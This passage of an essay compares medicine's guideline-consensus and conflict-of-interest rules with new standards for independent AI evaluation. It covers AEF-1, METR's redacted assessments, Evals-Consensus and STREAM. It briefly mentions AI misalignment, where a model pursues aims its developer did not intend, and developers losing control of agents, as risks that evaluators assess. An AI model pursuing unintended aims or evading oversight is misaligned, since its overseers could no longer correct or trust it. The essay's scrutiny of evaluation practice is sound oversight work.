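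According to a Press Herald article, some nutrition scientists fear that repeated reversals on red meat will make people ignore dietary advice altogether. This is a reason to avoid hasty changes, but not necessarily to hide a divided vote. Someone who knew that three of 14 panellists had disagreed might be less surprised if a later panel changed the advice.

The two aims conflict less than they appear to in these disputes, because a document can give one clear recommendation and print the vote and the dissenters' reasons beside it. It is still uncertain whether readers would then follow the advice less often. Researchers could test this by randomly giving doctors one of three versions of a guideline: the recommendation alone, with the vote, or with the vote and a minority statement. They could measure how many doctors in each group intended to follow it, then tell all of them that a later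 panel had reversed the advice and measure how much each group still trusted the organization.

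## Conflicts of interest among guideline authors and AI evaluators

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or intellectual stake that could bias a person's judgement. For example, a drug's manufacturer may be paying some of the panellists who vote on it, which a published vote count would not show. Someone with a conflict can still judge fairly, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they did. Medicine's rules therefore deal with the stake itself, which people can declare or give up, rather than with whether it swayed anyone.

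### How common the ties were

*Relationships Between Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Choudhry, Stelfox and Detsky, 2002) surveyed 192 authors of 44 guidelines on common adult diseases. Of the 100 who answered, 87% had some tie to a drug company, 38% had worked for one as an employee or consultant, and 59% had ties to a company whose drugs their own guideline considered. Only two of the guidelines declared individual authors' ties, so readers could rarely have known about them.

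Only 7% of the respondents thought that their own ties had influenced the recommendations, but 19% thought that their co-authors' ties had. Both figures could be accurate, since several respondents may have had the same co-author in mind. Still, the difference is a reason not to let panellists decide for themselves whether their own ties matter.

Nearly half of the authors did not reply, and those who did may have been unrepresentative. Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members* by checking declarations and searching for ties themselves. They covered 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol, which had 288 panel members. Of these, 150 (52%) had a financial conflict, including 12 who had not declared it. Five of the guidelines contained no declarations. Six of the 12 chairs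 the researchers could identify had a conflict.

The two studies covered different diseases and counted different things, so the fall from 87% to 52% does not show that ties became less common. Within the second study, 16% of members on government-sponsored panels had conflicts, compared with 69% on the others. So organizers could find experts without ties, at least for two very common conditions. It might be harder for a rare disease that only a few dozen doctors treat.

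### Whether ties go with favourable advice

Counting financial ties doesn't show that they affect recommendations. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared documents by authors with and without financial conflicts. Four of the studies, covering 86 clinical guidelines, could be pooled. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69.

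If 50 of every 100 guidelines by authors without conflicts favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.26 would mean that 63 of every 100 by authors with conflicts did. The interval runs from about 47 to 85 of every 100, so these studies alone are compatible with no association or with a very large one. When the reviewers added reports by advisory committees, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the ratio stayed at 1.26 and its interval narrowed to between 1.09 and 1.44. The combined result is reasonable evidence of an association across expert advice in general, but weaker evidence of one in guidelines specifically.

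Nobody has randomly assigned panellists to receive consulting fees, so even a precise ratio would not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Companies look for speakers and consultants among doctors who already like their products, in which case the opinion came before the payment. A company with a very effective new drug may also hire many experts, and the recommendations for it may be justified.

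An organizer may not need to know whether payments sway doctors or companies hire doctors who already favour their drugs. A panel made up of those companies' consultants is lopsided either way, so limiting the number of consultants helps. It helps less if payments and favourable recommendations are associated only because good drugs attract more money.

The reviewers found much less research on professional interests. A surgeon may earn a living from an operation without taking money from industry. In Ayanian's survey, doctors at hospitals that offered heart procedures rated a related test as more appropriate than other doctors did, which suggests that professional interests can also affect judgment.

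### The Surviving Sepsis guideline

The best-known case involved Xigris, Eli Lilly's drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. US regulators approved it in 2001 based on one trial, in which 24.7% of treated patients died within 28 days, compared with 30.8% of those given a placebo. The regulators' outside advisers had split 10 to 10 over whether to approve it.

In *Surviving Sepsis — Practice Guidelines, Marketing Campaigns, and Eli Lilly*, Eichacker, Natanson and Danner (2006), three researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, described how Lilly responded to disappointing sales of its sepsis drug, Xigris. The company hired a public relations firm and gave $1.8 million to a task force on rationing in intensive care, which drew attention to the idea that hospitals were withholding treatments to save money. It also provided more than 90% of the early funding for the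 Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which three medical societies ran. The campaign's 2004 guideline recommended Xigris for patients at high risk of death.

The guideline states that industry had no input into its recommendations. This may well be true, and the recommendation was consistent with the trial and the regulator's approval. A panel with no industry ties might have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. But Lilly had helped pay for both the guideline and the campaign that promoted it to hospitals.

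The guideline's grading system also favoured the drug. On a scale from A to E, the recommendation for Xigris got a B, while the one for giving antibiotics within the first hour got an E. Few researchers would run a trial that withheld antibiotics from patients with sepsis, so there was no randomised evidence to raise that grade. Treatments tested in randomised trials get higher grades under such systems, and a company with a patent has a reason to pay for those trials that nobody has for an old, cheap treatment.

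In 2011, a trial found that 26.4% of patients given Xigris died, compared with 24.2% of those given a placebo, and Lilly withdrew the drug. The failure shows that the recommendation was wrong, but not that money caused the mistake, because one promising trial can also mislead people with no financial stake.

### Limits on chairs and majorities

Disclosure alone would not have kept Lilly's money out of the sepsis campaign. Later rules required more than disclosure, and the table compares three of them. The last column applies each rule to an invented group of 15 people.

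| Rules | Who may lead | Other members | People with conflicts allowed in a group of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) | Nobody with a conflict may be chair or co-chair | Those with conflicts must be a minority, and none at all if possible | Up to 7 |
| Guidelines International Network, *Principles for Disclosure of Interests and Management of Conflicts in Guidelines* (2015) | A chair should have no conflict. If that is impossible, a co-chair without one leads | Nobody with a direct financial conflict may decide the direction or strength of a recommendation | None in the decision, though some may join the discussion |
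| Cochrane, policy for its library's content (2020) | The first and last authors must have no conflict | At least two-thirds of the authors must have none | Up to 5 |

Cochrane's rule covers systematic review authors, not guideline panels. Cochrane had previously asked only that a majority of a review's authors have no conflicts. The Institute of Medicine also told panel members to sell investments in companies that the guideline could affect and to stop taking part in those companies' marketing.

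The numerical limits matter less than they may seem to. Under the Institute of Medicine's rule, seven consultants on a panel of 15 could vote as a bloc and would need only one more vote for a majority. The Guidelines International Network's rule takes away the consultants' votes, which is simpler and harder to get around.

Many specialists object that such rules remove the people who know the most. A doctor who has run every major trial of a drug has probably taken money from its manufacturer and may know about a side effect that the published papers barely mention. A panel without that doctor could make an avoidable mistake.

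The usual reply is that a panel can hear from an expert without giving the expert a vote, as the NIH's consensus conferences did. The Guidelines International Network also allows experts with conflicts to discuss particular topics, as long as the panel hears a balance of opinion. I find this mostly convincing, but a respected specialist can still sway a panel without voting. The organizers could at least publish what the expert told the panel, so others could check it.

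The problem is less serious for reporting guidelines. ACCORD's steering committee included drug-company employees, and under its checklist, authors should disclose the conflicts of organizers and panellists. None of the items recommends a drug, so the employers had no sales directly at stake. But drug companies do pay for consensus exercises, so they had an interest in what the checklist would make sponsors reveal. Readers can see the employers' names in the paper, and they can judge the items for themselves more easily than they could judge a recommendation that rests on hundreds of trials.

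### What AEF-1 requires

Outside evaluators of AI models have begun to write their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organizations that test AI systems or study how to test them. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On 4 December 2025, the forum published a standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in.

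Section 2.2 of the standard, on ownership and control, states that the system provider (the company whose model is being tested) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 deals with other conflicts and mostly requires disclosure. One clause covers shares, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Another covers anyone who works on the evaluation while also working for the tested company or a direct competitor.

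The AEF-1 standard allows developers to pay evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped write it, says it meets the payment clauses by disclosing in every public report whether the company covered the cost of the test, which some do and others don't, and by never accepting money that depends on the results. Similarly, an accountant's client pays for an audit but isn't allowed to make the fee depend on a clean result.

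SecureBio lets developers see a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio may also withhold details that could help someone make a biological weapon. If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions, so readers know when the published evidence doesn't fully support those conclusions.

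AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, sets five conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. The first is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership, since under it no frontier AI company (one with the most advanced models) should own or govern an embedded evaluator, even one that is assessing a different company. Frontier companies should also have no other significant commercial business with the evaluator, and no payment or reward may depend on its findings.

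The other conditions are about the work itself:

- Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only specified interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
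- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The signatories included staff of Transluce, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. All three organizations would benefit if every developer had to bring in several outside evaluators and protect the evaluators' funding. This doesn't make the conditions wrong, but these signatories have a professional stake in what they recommend, as surgeons do when they write a guideline on surgery. The many signatories from universities only partly offset that.

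### Bak-Coleman's two objections

The most detailed criticism of the forum came from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman in two blog posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), maps ties among the forum's members, AI companies and charities, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to the causes its members think will do the most good. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organization, had earlier advised OpenAI and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that directs donors' money.

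Using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, he judges these ties by whether publishing them in full would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment. He then asks how people would react if oil or tobacco companies had a similar relationship with their evaluators.

METR's funding rules address some conflicts of interest. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and a government AI institute, so it doesn't depend only on effective altruists. But it also receives money from pooled funds, including Longview's. The rule as METR states it does not mention investors, so someone who owns a large stake in an AI company but doesn't work there could apparently still donate.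 METR also uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies, which a researcher could reasonably count as in-kind support.

Bak-Coleman's network shows that ties exist, but not how they affect assessments. In medicine, Nejstgaard and colleagues could compare guidelines by authors with and without conflicts. The same comparison would be hard to do for AI evaluation, because few evaluators have had deep access and most of them appear in the same network. The direction of any bias is also less obvious than with a drug company. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Either preference could damage an evaluator's judgement, but the medical rules that Bak-Coleman cites mainly guard against the first.

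People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He calls the standard full of loopholes. He notes that the journal editors' committee states its conflict policy in about a page, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. The comparison of length is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, methods and sensitive information. His point about the references is better, because medicine had already argued over most of these questions for years.

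His strongest specific objection concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist asks about people who work for a developer at the same time as they evaluate it, which misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is discussing an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

| What happened | What AEF-1's employment question would catch |
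|---|---|
| An evaluator who was assessing Anthropic was also in talks with it about a job | Nothing, so the checklist correctly recorded "No" |
| A former OpenAI consultant, named as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce | Nothing, if the consulting had ended |
| A researcher left OpenAI for METR and was credited on a report that assessed OpenAI | Nothing, because the employment had ended |

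The wording supports Bak-Coleman, but section 2.4 also has a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." A recent job at the company under assessment would surely count, so an evaluator could answer the employment question truthfully and still fail the standard by omitting that job. In the first example, METR disclosed the job talks, and Bak-Coleman links to the disclosure. In the third, he says the researcher's recent employment does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. The contrast supports his case for a specific question. The trials of CONSORT also suggest that authors respond better to precise requests than to general ones, and a question about the past four years would add one line.

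He also points out that section 2.2 rules out control by the company under test but not by its competitors. Under the wording he quotes, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares that OpenAI held. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competitor as relevant, and a panellist with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

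His example is Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an outside assessor in November 2026. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic still has the stake or has any control. Under the forum's own letter, no frontier company could own or govern an embedded evaluator, which already addresses most of this problem. A small shareholding without a board seat would probably still be allowed, and readers would have to rely on disclosure.

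In the second post, Bak-Coleman also describes a hypothetical evaluator with several conflicts of interest. The man left an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and now evaluates the same company. During the assessment, the company offers him a well-paid job. He worries that a bad report would mean no further invitations. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. Questions about the shares and the job offer would be easy to add, but the wish to be invited back is much harder to deal with because every evaluator has it.

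### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Developers' terms for outside evaluators changed quickly during 2026, as METR's work shows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its first assessment across several companies, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could leave the project silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact non-public details. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

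METR was unusually open about the effect of this arrangement. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the project's design and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. An editor might cut such claims for good reasons, but METR says its relationships with companies were part of the reason. METR stands by its conclusions.

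Some later terms were tighter. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusion during its check. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A right of veto therefore does not always produce a favorable review, but if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have seen the review.

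On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave a METR team access like that of Anthropic's employees and gave up the right to veto METR's reports, but it can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The letter's condition on other commercial business would matter more for a firm like Accenture, which sells services to companies of every kind, than for a small nonprofit.

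Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how the redactions worked in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

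That is better than silent redaction, because readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure about it. In medicine, other experts could reread the trials and argue for a different interpretation, as they did over the HPV vaccines. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to trust METR's interpretation or set it aside.

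OpenAI announced broadly similar terms in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and another evaluator, Apollo Research, each with a set scope. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessment or agreement | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
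| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Leave silently and redact non-public information, but not veto the report |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

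The letter's condition is narrower than any of these because it would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect specified interests. A developer could reasonably argue that almost any detail about how it trains models is intellectual property. If so, the time limit would help readers more than the list of interests, because they would eventually see the evidence.

### Control of the thing being tested

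Most conflict-of-interest rules in medicine concern who takes part. If a specialist has taken money from a drug company, the organizers can replace the specialist or take away their vote. Replacement works because the new specialist can read the same published trials without asking the company. Drug companies do withhold information that reviewers want, and only they can supply an unapproved drug. But once a drug is on the market, independent researchers can usually test it themselves. Investigators in Britain's RECOVERY trial, for example, did not need any manufacturer's approval to give patients dexamethasone.

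An AI evaluator has fewer ways to avoid relying on the developer. Before a model is released, only the developer can provide access to it. After release, outsiders can test the public version, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), they can run it on their own computers. If the weights are not published, the developer still controls access to versions without safeguards, the full record of the model's reasoning, and information about how the developer's staff use and monitor the model. Evaluators may need all of these to assess catastrophic risk.

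So even an evaluator with no shares, no donors with a stake and no former employees of the company would need the company's permission to do the next assessment. None of the medical rules in the table covers this dependence, because guideline panels rarely have it. In my view, this dependence is the most important difference between the two fields, and METR's account of its own compromises is the best evidence that it affects published work.

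Some proposals would weaken this dependence by changing who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with initial funding through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. An evaluator would then lose less income by offending one company, though the money would still come from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies chose, and proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding.

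A developer can create a conflict of interest by choosing its evaluator as well as by paying it. If several evaluators are qualified, the developer can avoid the harshest one and cite the unredacted report as independent confirmation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

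If a company stopped inviting an evaluator, neither a fund nor an accreditation body would restore the evaluator's access. The forum's letter says that companies should not retaliate, and mentions lawsuits and loss of funding, but it does not say whether declining to renew access would count. A developer could partly address this by agreeing in advance to several assessments by the same evaluator, whatever the first one found. The evaluator would then have less to lose from an unflattering report, at least until the agreement came up for renewal.

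## The first consensus documents for AI evaluation

In 2024, people who tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities had few agreed methods to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wrote in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the measurement of AI safety was still immature, so researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. As late as October 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) described a "complete void" in ways of forming consensus on AI policy and argued that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, should fill it.

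The gap was already closing in evaluation, which is only one part of AI policy. Between August 2025 and July 2026, three groups published guidance on testing AI models or reporting the results. Eight authors wrote STREAM after consulting experts, Evals-Consensus ran a Delphi study with 121 participants, and a network of government institutes worked out a text among its members. Medical researchers who study AI had started earlier and had to invent much less.

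### Adding to a checklist that already exists

CONSORT-AI (2020) added 14 items to the existing CONSORT checklist for trials of AI tools. Trial reports must state, for example, which version of the algorithm was used. The group chose the additions through a literature review, a Delphi survey and a two-day meeting, much as the main CONSORT group does. STARD-AI (2025) extended the STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy in a similar way. TRIPOD-LLM (2025), which covers studies of language models in health care, used a faster Delphi survey, and its developers planned to keep updating it because the models change quickly.

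The AI extension probably benefited more from CONSORT's existing checklist and its adoption by journals than from reusing its procedure. A trial of an AI tool still has patients, a comparison group and an outcome, so most of CONSORT applies unchanged. Journals that already ask for a CONSORT checklist can also ask for the AI items. People who test general-purpose models have no parent checklist to extend, and they often aren't submitting to a journal that could require one.

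REFORMS (2024) had no parent checklist either. It is for scientists who use machine learning as a research tool, such as to predict which patients will fall ill. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 questions among themselves, without a large survey. Some of the questions concern leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. AI evaluators have the same problem and usually call it contamination. Scientists who train their own models can check their data for leakage, but an outside tester of a commercial model usually can't see the training data and may have no good way to check, even when a checklist includes the question.

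Some of this earlier work reached Evals-Consensus through its literature review, which included REFORMS, STREAM and TRIPOD+AI, an older relative of TRIPOD-LLM.

### The review behind Evals-Consensus

*Evaluation Cards* contains the review. Its authors borrowed medicine's rules for reviewing literature as well as its voting procedure. They registered their method in advance and filled in a PRISMA checklist. They searched two databases in June 2025 and accepted experts' suggestions until the end of the year.

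| Where the papers came from | Found | Left after a check of titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a library of preprints | 612 | 42 |
| Google Scholar | 50 | 15 |
| Elicit, an AI search tool | 50 | 10 |
| Experts' suggestions | 27 | 27 |
| Papers cited by other papers | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 748 | 103 |

The reviewers read the 103 papers in full, rejected 48 and removed three duplicates, which left 52. Half of the rejected papers were too narrow in scope.

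The database search was weaker than the total of 748 suggests. Google Scholar returned more than 100,000 results, and the reviewers sorted them by date and took the first 50. They explain that relevance fell sharply after the first 20, but because the list was sorted by date, the cutoff may have excluded older papers that were more relevant. The arXiv search looked only at titles, so the reviewers could easily have missed an important paper with an unusual title unless an expert suggested it.

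Experts and citations supplied 5% of the papers at the start but 35% of those that the reviewers read in full. The experts were people and organizations already publishing on evaluation standards, and at least two of the final 52 papers were by members of the review team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it gave people who had already proposed standards a good deal of influence over the list that the panel later rated. The reviewers acknowledge that their method may favour well-known work.

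A larger difference from medicine is that the reviewers collected advice instead of trial results. The review for WHO's corticosteroid guideline pooled trials that measured whether patients lived or died, but the 52 papers in this review were mostly frameworks, recommendations and position papers. The reviewers copied out 730 statements, such as a call to report the standard deviation along with the average score, and sorted them by stage of work and purpose. They did not rate the certainty of the evidence, and they judged that the usual tools for detecting bias in studies did not apply.

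A review like this can show what people recommend, but not whether their advice makes a test more accurate. Twenty papers might all recommend a practice because it works, or because researchers picked it up from one another's papers. CONSORT's drafters often lacked direct evidence too, but they at least searched for studies of bias in trials.

The counts of recommendations are also easy to overinterpret. Of the 730 statements, 44% concerned reporting and transparency, while 2% concerned instrumentation, meaning the software and technical set-up for running a test. The reviewers infer that the field sees its weaknesses more as failures of disclosure than of practice. They may be right, but they searched Google Scholar for guidelines, standards and frameworks, which tend to contain a lot of advice on reporting. Counting statements also gives a checklist with dozens of items far more weight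 than a paper with one very good idea.

Two reviewers classified each statement, and their agreement was very high, with kappas of about 0.87 to 0.90 for categories that allowed only one label. According to the paper, they worked independently. But under its codebook, the instructions for classifying statements, reviewers should flag a coding that seems incorrect, not one that merely has a reasonable alternative. This rule would raise agreement if the second reviewer was checking the first one's labels. GPT-5.2, a language model, drafted the codebook, and a team member then corrected and substantially edited it.

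The codebook takes some of its examples from the second version of the Delphi list, so the team apparently had a draft list before it settled the coding rules, and did not derive the list mechanically from the 730 codings. The team compared seven existing evaluation frameworks and merged their contents into 11 categories. After experts commented, it reduced these to five: design, preparation before the run, the run itself, later use and maintenance, and publication. The five categories contain 32 practices, most of which have three or four more specific sub-items.

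### What 121 people agreed on

In February 2026, Evals-Consensus invited people from government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice to take part and let them volunteer on its website (Tidler, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*). As with CONSORT 2025, which had a sign-up form, different volunteers might have given different answers.

The Delphi had two rounds and 121 participants in four stakeholder groups, which included AI labs, auditors and government bodies. The participants reached consensus on 27 of the 32 practices (84%) and 73 of the 109 sub-items (67%).

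The lower figure for sub-items is unsurprising, because people can agree on a general aim while disagreeing about what it requires. For example, one practice on the list is to explain clearly who an evaluation's stakeholders are and what roles they have. One of its sub-items is to state who built the test and who ran it. Another is to include a "positionality statement" covering, among other things, political or ideological commitments that may have affected the design. Someone could easily support the practice and the first of these sub-items but object to the second.

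If the organizers had asked only about the 32 practices, the results would have overstated the panel's agreement. Evaluators need the sub-items to decide what to put in a report, so 67% is probably the better measure of how much the panel agreed on.

Evals-Consensus distinguishes "broad" from "strong" consensus. Breadth across groups is separate from the size of the overall majority, so a strong majority may not be broad. In the invented vote on two checklist items, for example, Item B had 80% of all votes but the support of only three in ten developers. Anyone citing an item as having strong consensus should therefore check how each group voted.

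Saeri and colleagues defined consensus more clearly in their Delphi on AI risks, at least for the ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. A panel split evenly between two neighbouring ratings would therefore not have reached consensus.

### The dispute over piloting and pre-run checks

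Labs, auditors and government bodies split on piloting and on checks before the run. The list describes both in some detail:

| Practice | What the evaluator would have to do |
|---|---|
| Piloting | Try the test on a few chosen systems, compare it with human, random or earlier-model scores, look for faults in the scoring, and check whether models already score near the maximum |
| Pre-run checks | Publicly register the hypotheses, methods and decision rules, confirm that the questions and scoring code work, and record what score to expect |

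The arguments for registering evaluation plans and running pilots are strong in principle. An evaluator who has registered a plan to average ten runs can't report only the best one without visibly departing from the plan, and a pilot can expose a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong. Medicine has a similar practice, trial registration, which journal editors eventually had to require.

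The burdens differ by group, though. If an auditor gets five days with an unreleased model, a two-day pilot on it would use up 40% of that time. A lab can pilot its test on older models whenever it likes, but publicly registering a plan may reveal that a new model is on the way. A government institute testing whether models help with biological weapons may not want to publish its decision rules. The groups could plausibly have split for these reasons without anyone doubting the value of a pilot.

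An evaluator can satisfy most of the 32 practices through honest disclosure, as with CONSORT's item on blinding, because they require evaluators to explain, note or document something. But at least nine also require them to do something, such as quantify uncertainty, train the people who score the answers, or pilot the test. An evaluator who skipped the pilot and admitted it would have reported honestly but would not have followed the practice.

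Several practices combine performing and reporting in one sentence, as in "Perform and report statistical analyses." A panellist might think that evaluators should report any power calculation they made (an estimate of whether the test is large enough to detect a difference) but not that every evaluator must make one, and a single rating can't express that view. Splitting such items, as the CONSORT group did in 2010, would let panellists rate each part separately.

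*Evaluation Cards* handled pilot runs and pre-run commitments differently. The review that fed its Delphi also supplied the structure for a software tool that collects published evaluation results. The tool leaves out both items because they seldom appear in published documents, and the paper refers evaluators to preregistration systems instead. *Evaluation Cards* argues that documentation requiring people to fill in new forms has not been widely adopted, so the tool draws most of its information from existing databases and accepts incomplete records. This makes it much easier to adopt than a checklist, but it can't collect information that was never recorded.

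*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, goes further on advance plans than the panel could. It presents a protocol with preregistration in its name. Tidler and colleagues describe the protocol as a guide for organizations that don't know how to start an evaluation, and completing it also produces the documentation. Two contributors to their digest helped write the protocol, so the description is not independent. Ten authors who all favour preregistration can make it central to their document without having to persuade 121 people. Evaluators who want a demanding standard may prefer the protocol, but it is weak evidence of what the field would accept.

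### Length and signatures

Trials of medical checklists give some reason to worry about the length of Evals-Consensus. ARRIVE's 38-part form hardly improved papers, and Evals-Consensus has 73 sub-items, counting only those that reached consensus.

Checking all 73 sub-items would take about 13 hours per report at the pace of the specialist who checked manuscripts for *BMJ Open*, who took about 11 minutes per item. This estimate is crude, since many sub-items will not apply to a given test and some take seconds to check. It also assumes that somebody does the checking, which seemed to be the part that helped.

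Alongside the guidance, Evals-Consensus published a statement signed by individuals and organizations around the world. The AI Evaluation Digest saw the signatures as a sign of cross-sector support for shared practices. The signatures are encouraging, but endorsing shared practices is a smaller commitment than following 73 of them. Signatories also lack an editor's power to ask things of other people. A better measure of support would be how many signatories later publish evaluations that include the agreed details.

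### Eight authors and 23 experts

STREAM was developed through a shorter process. Its eight authors consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and published the standard in August 2025. It covers only reports of tests for chemical and biological dangers, and asks developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same tasks, and what they conclude from the results. A template helps companies supply this information, and outsiders can use the standard as a rubric to score a model report.

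A small group can write a coherent text quickly and doesn't have to weaken an item until everyone accepts it, but people outside the group can't tell how much agreement there was on each item. If an adviser objected to an item, the authors could change it, keep it or explain why they disagreed, so advisers had less say than a vote would have given them. STREAM is therefore best judged by its reasons for each item rather than as the consensus of 31 people.

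STREAM's narrow scope makes those reasons easier to assess, because a reader can ask whether a biosecurity specialist would need to know a given detail. Evals-Consensus has to serve people testing translation as well as people testing weapons knowledge, so some of its items are vague. STREAM also presents its advice on human uplift studies as preliminary and puts it in an appendix, so readers can tell it apart from the requirements.

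Biological evaluations of AI involve details that experts may not be able to share, a problem that neither a vote nor good drafting can solve. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on these evaluations. The group plans to study how well tests measure what they are meant to, and to distinguish cases where AI helps a less expert person from those where it extends what a capable person can do (NTI, 2026). But members will not request or exchange benchmark questions, evaluation data, source code or non-public details of how systems are set up.

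That restriction is understandable because much of this material is commercially sensitive or dangerous. But it means the group will have to agree on methods without jointly reviewing the data that might show which ones work.

### The governments' network

The third route was through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States, is not a member.

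In December 2025, the network's members met representatives of industry and technical organizations in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, the conference that Bommasani had wanted to lead such work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, hosted the meeting. The network published its areas of agreement and a list of open questions in February 2026. It completed its first guidance document in July, when members met in Seoul alongside another machine-learning conference (UK AISI, 2026).

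As host, CAISI had a good deal of influence on the result. CAISI (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts," among them its own draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. The July guidance then built on existing documents, of which NAAIMES (2026) names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable. This is not unusual, since CONSORT's executive group also drafts the proposals that its panel rates. CAISI had put its draft out for public comment, so outsiders could object. But CAISI was not neutral, because it also said that it would continue to advocate for US interests in these discussions.

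Unlike STREAM, the guidance is more about conducting evaluations than reporting them. It describes the steps for third-party evaluators in order: deciding what to measure, choosing an existing evaluation, running it, recording the settings and checking the detailed results for errors. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the guidance is meant for organizations that assess models for governments and businesses. A government that buys such an assessment could write the guidance into the contract, which would give it more force than most voluntary checklists.

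The network was also open about where it had failed to agree. UK AISI lists several questions that members left unsettled:

- which measures evaluators should give priority to when money, staff and time are short
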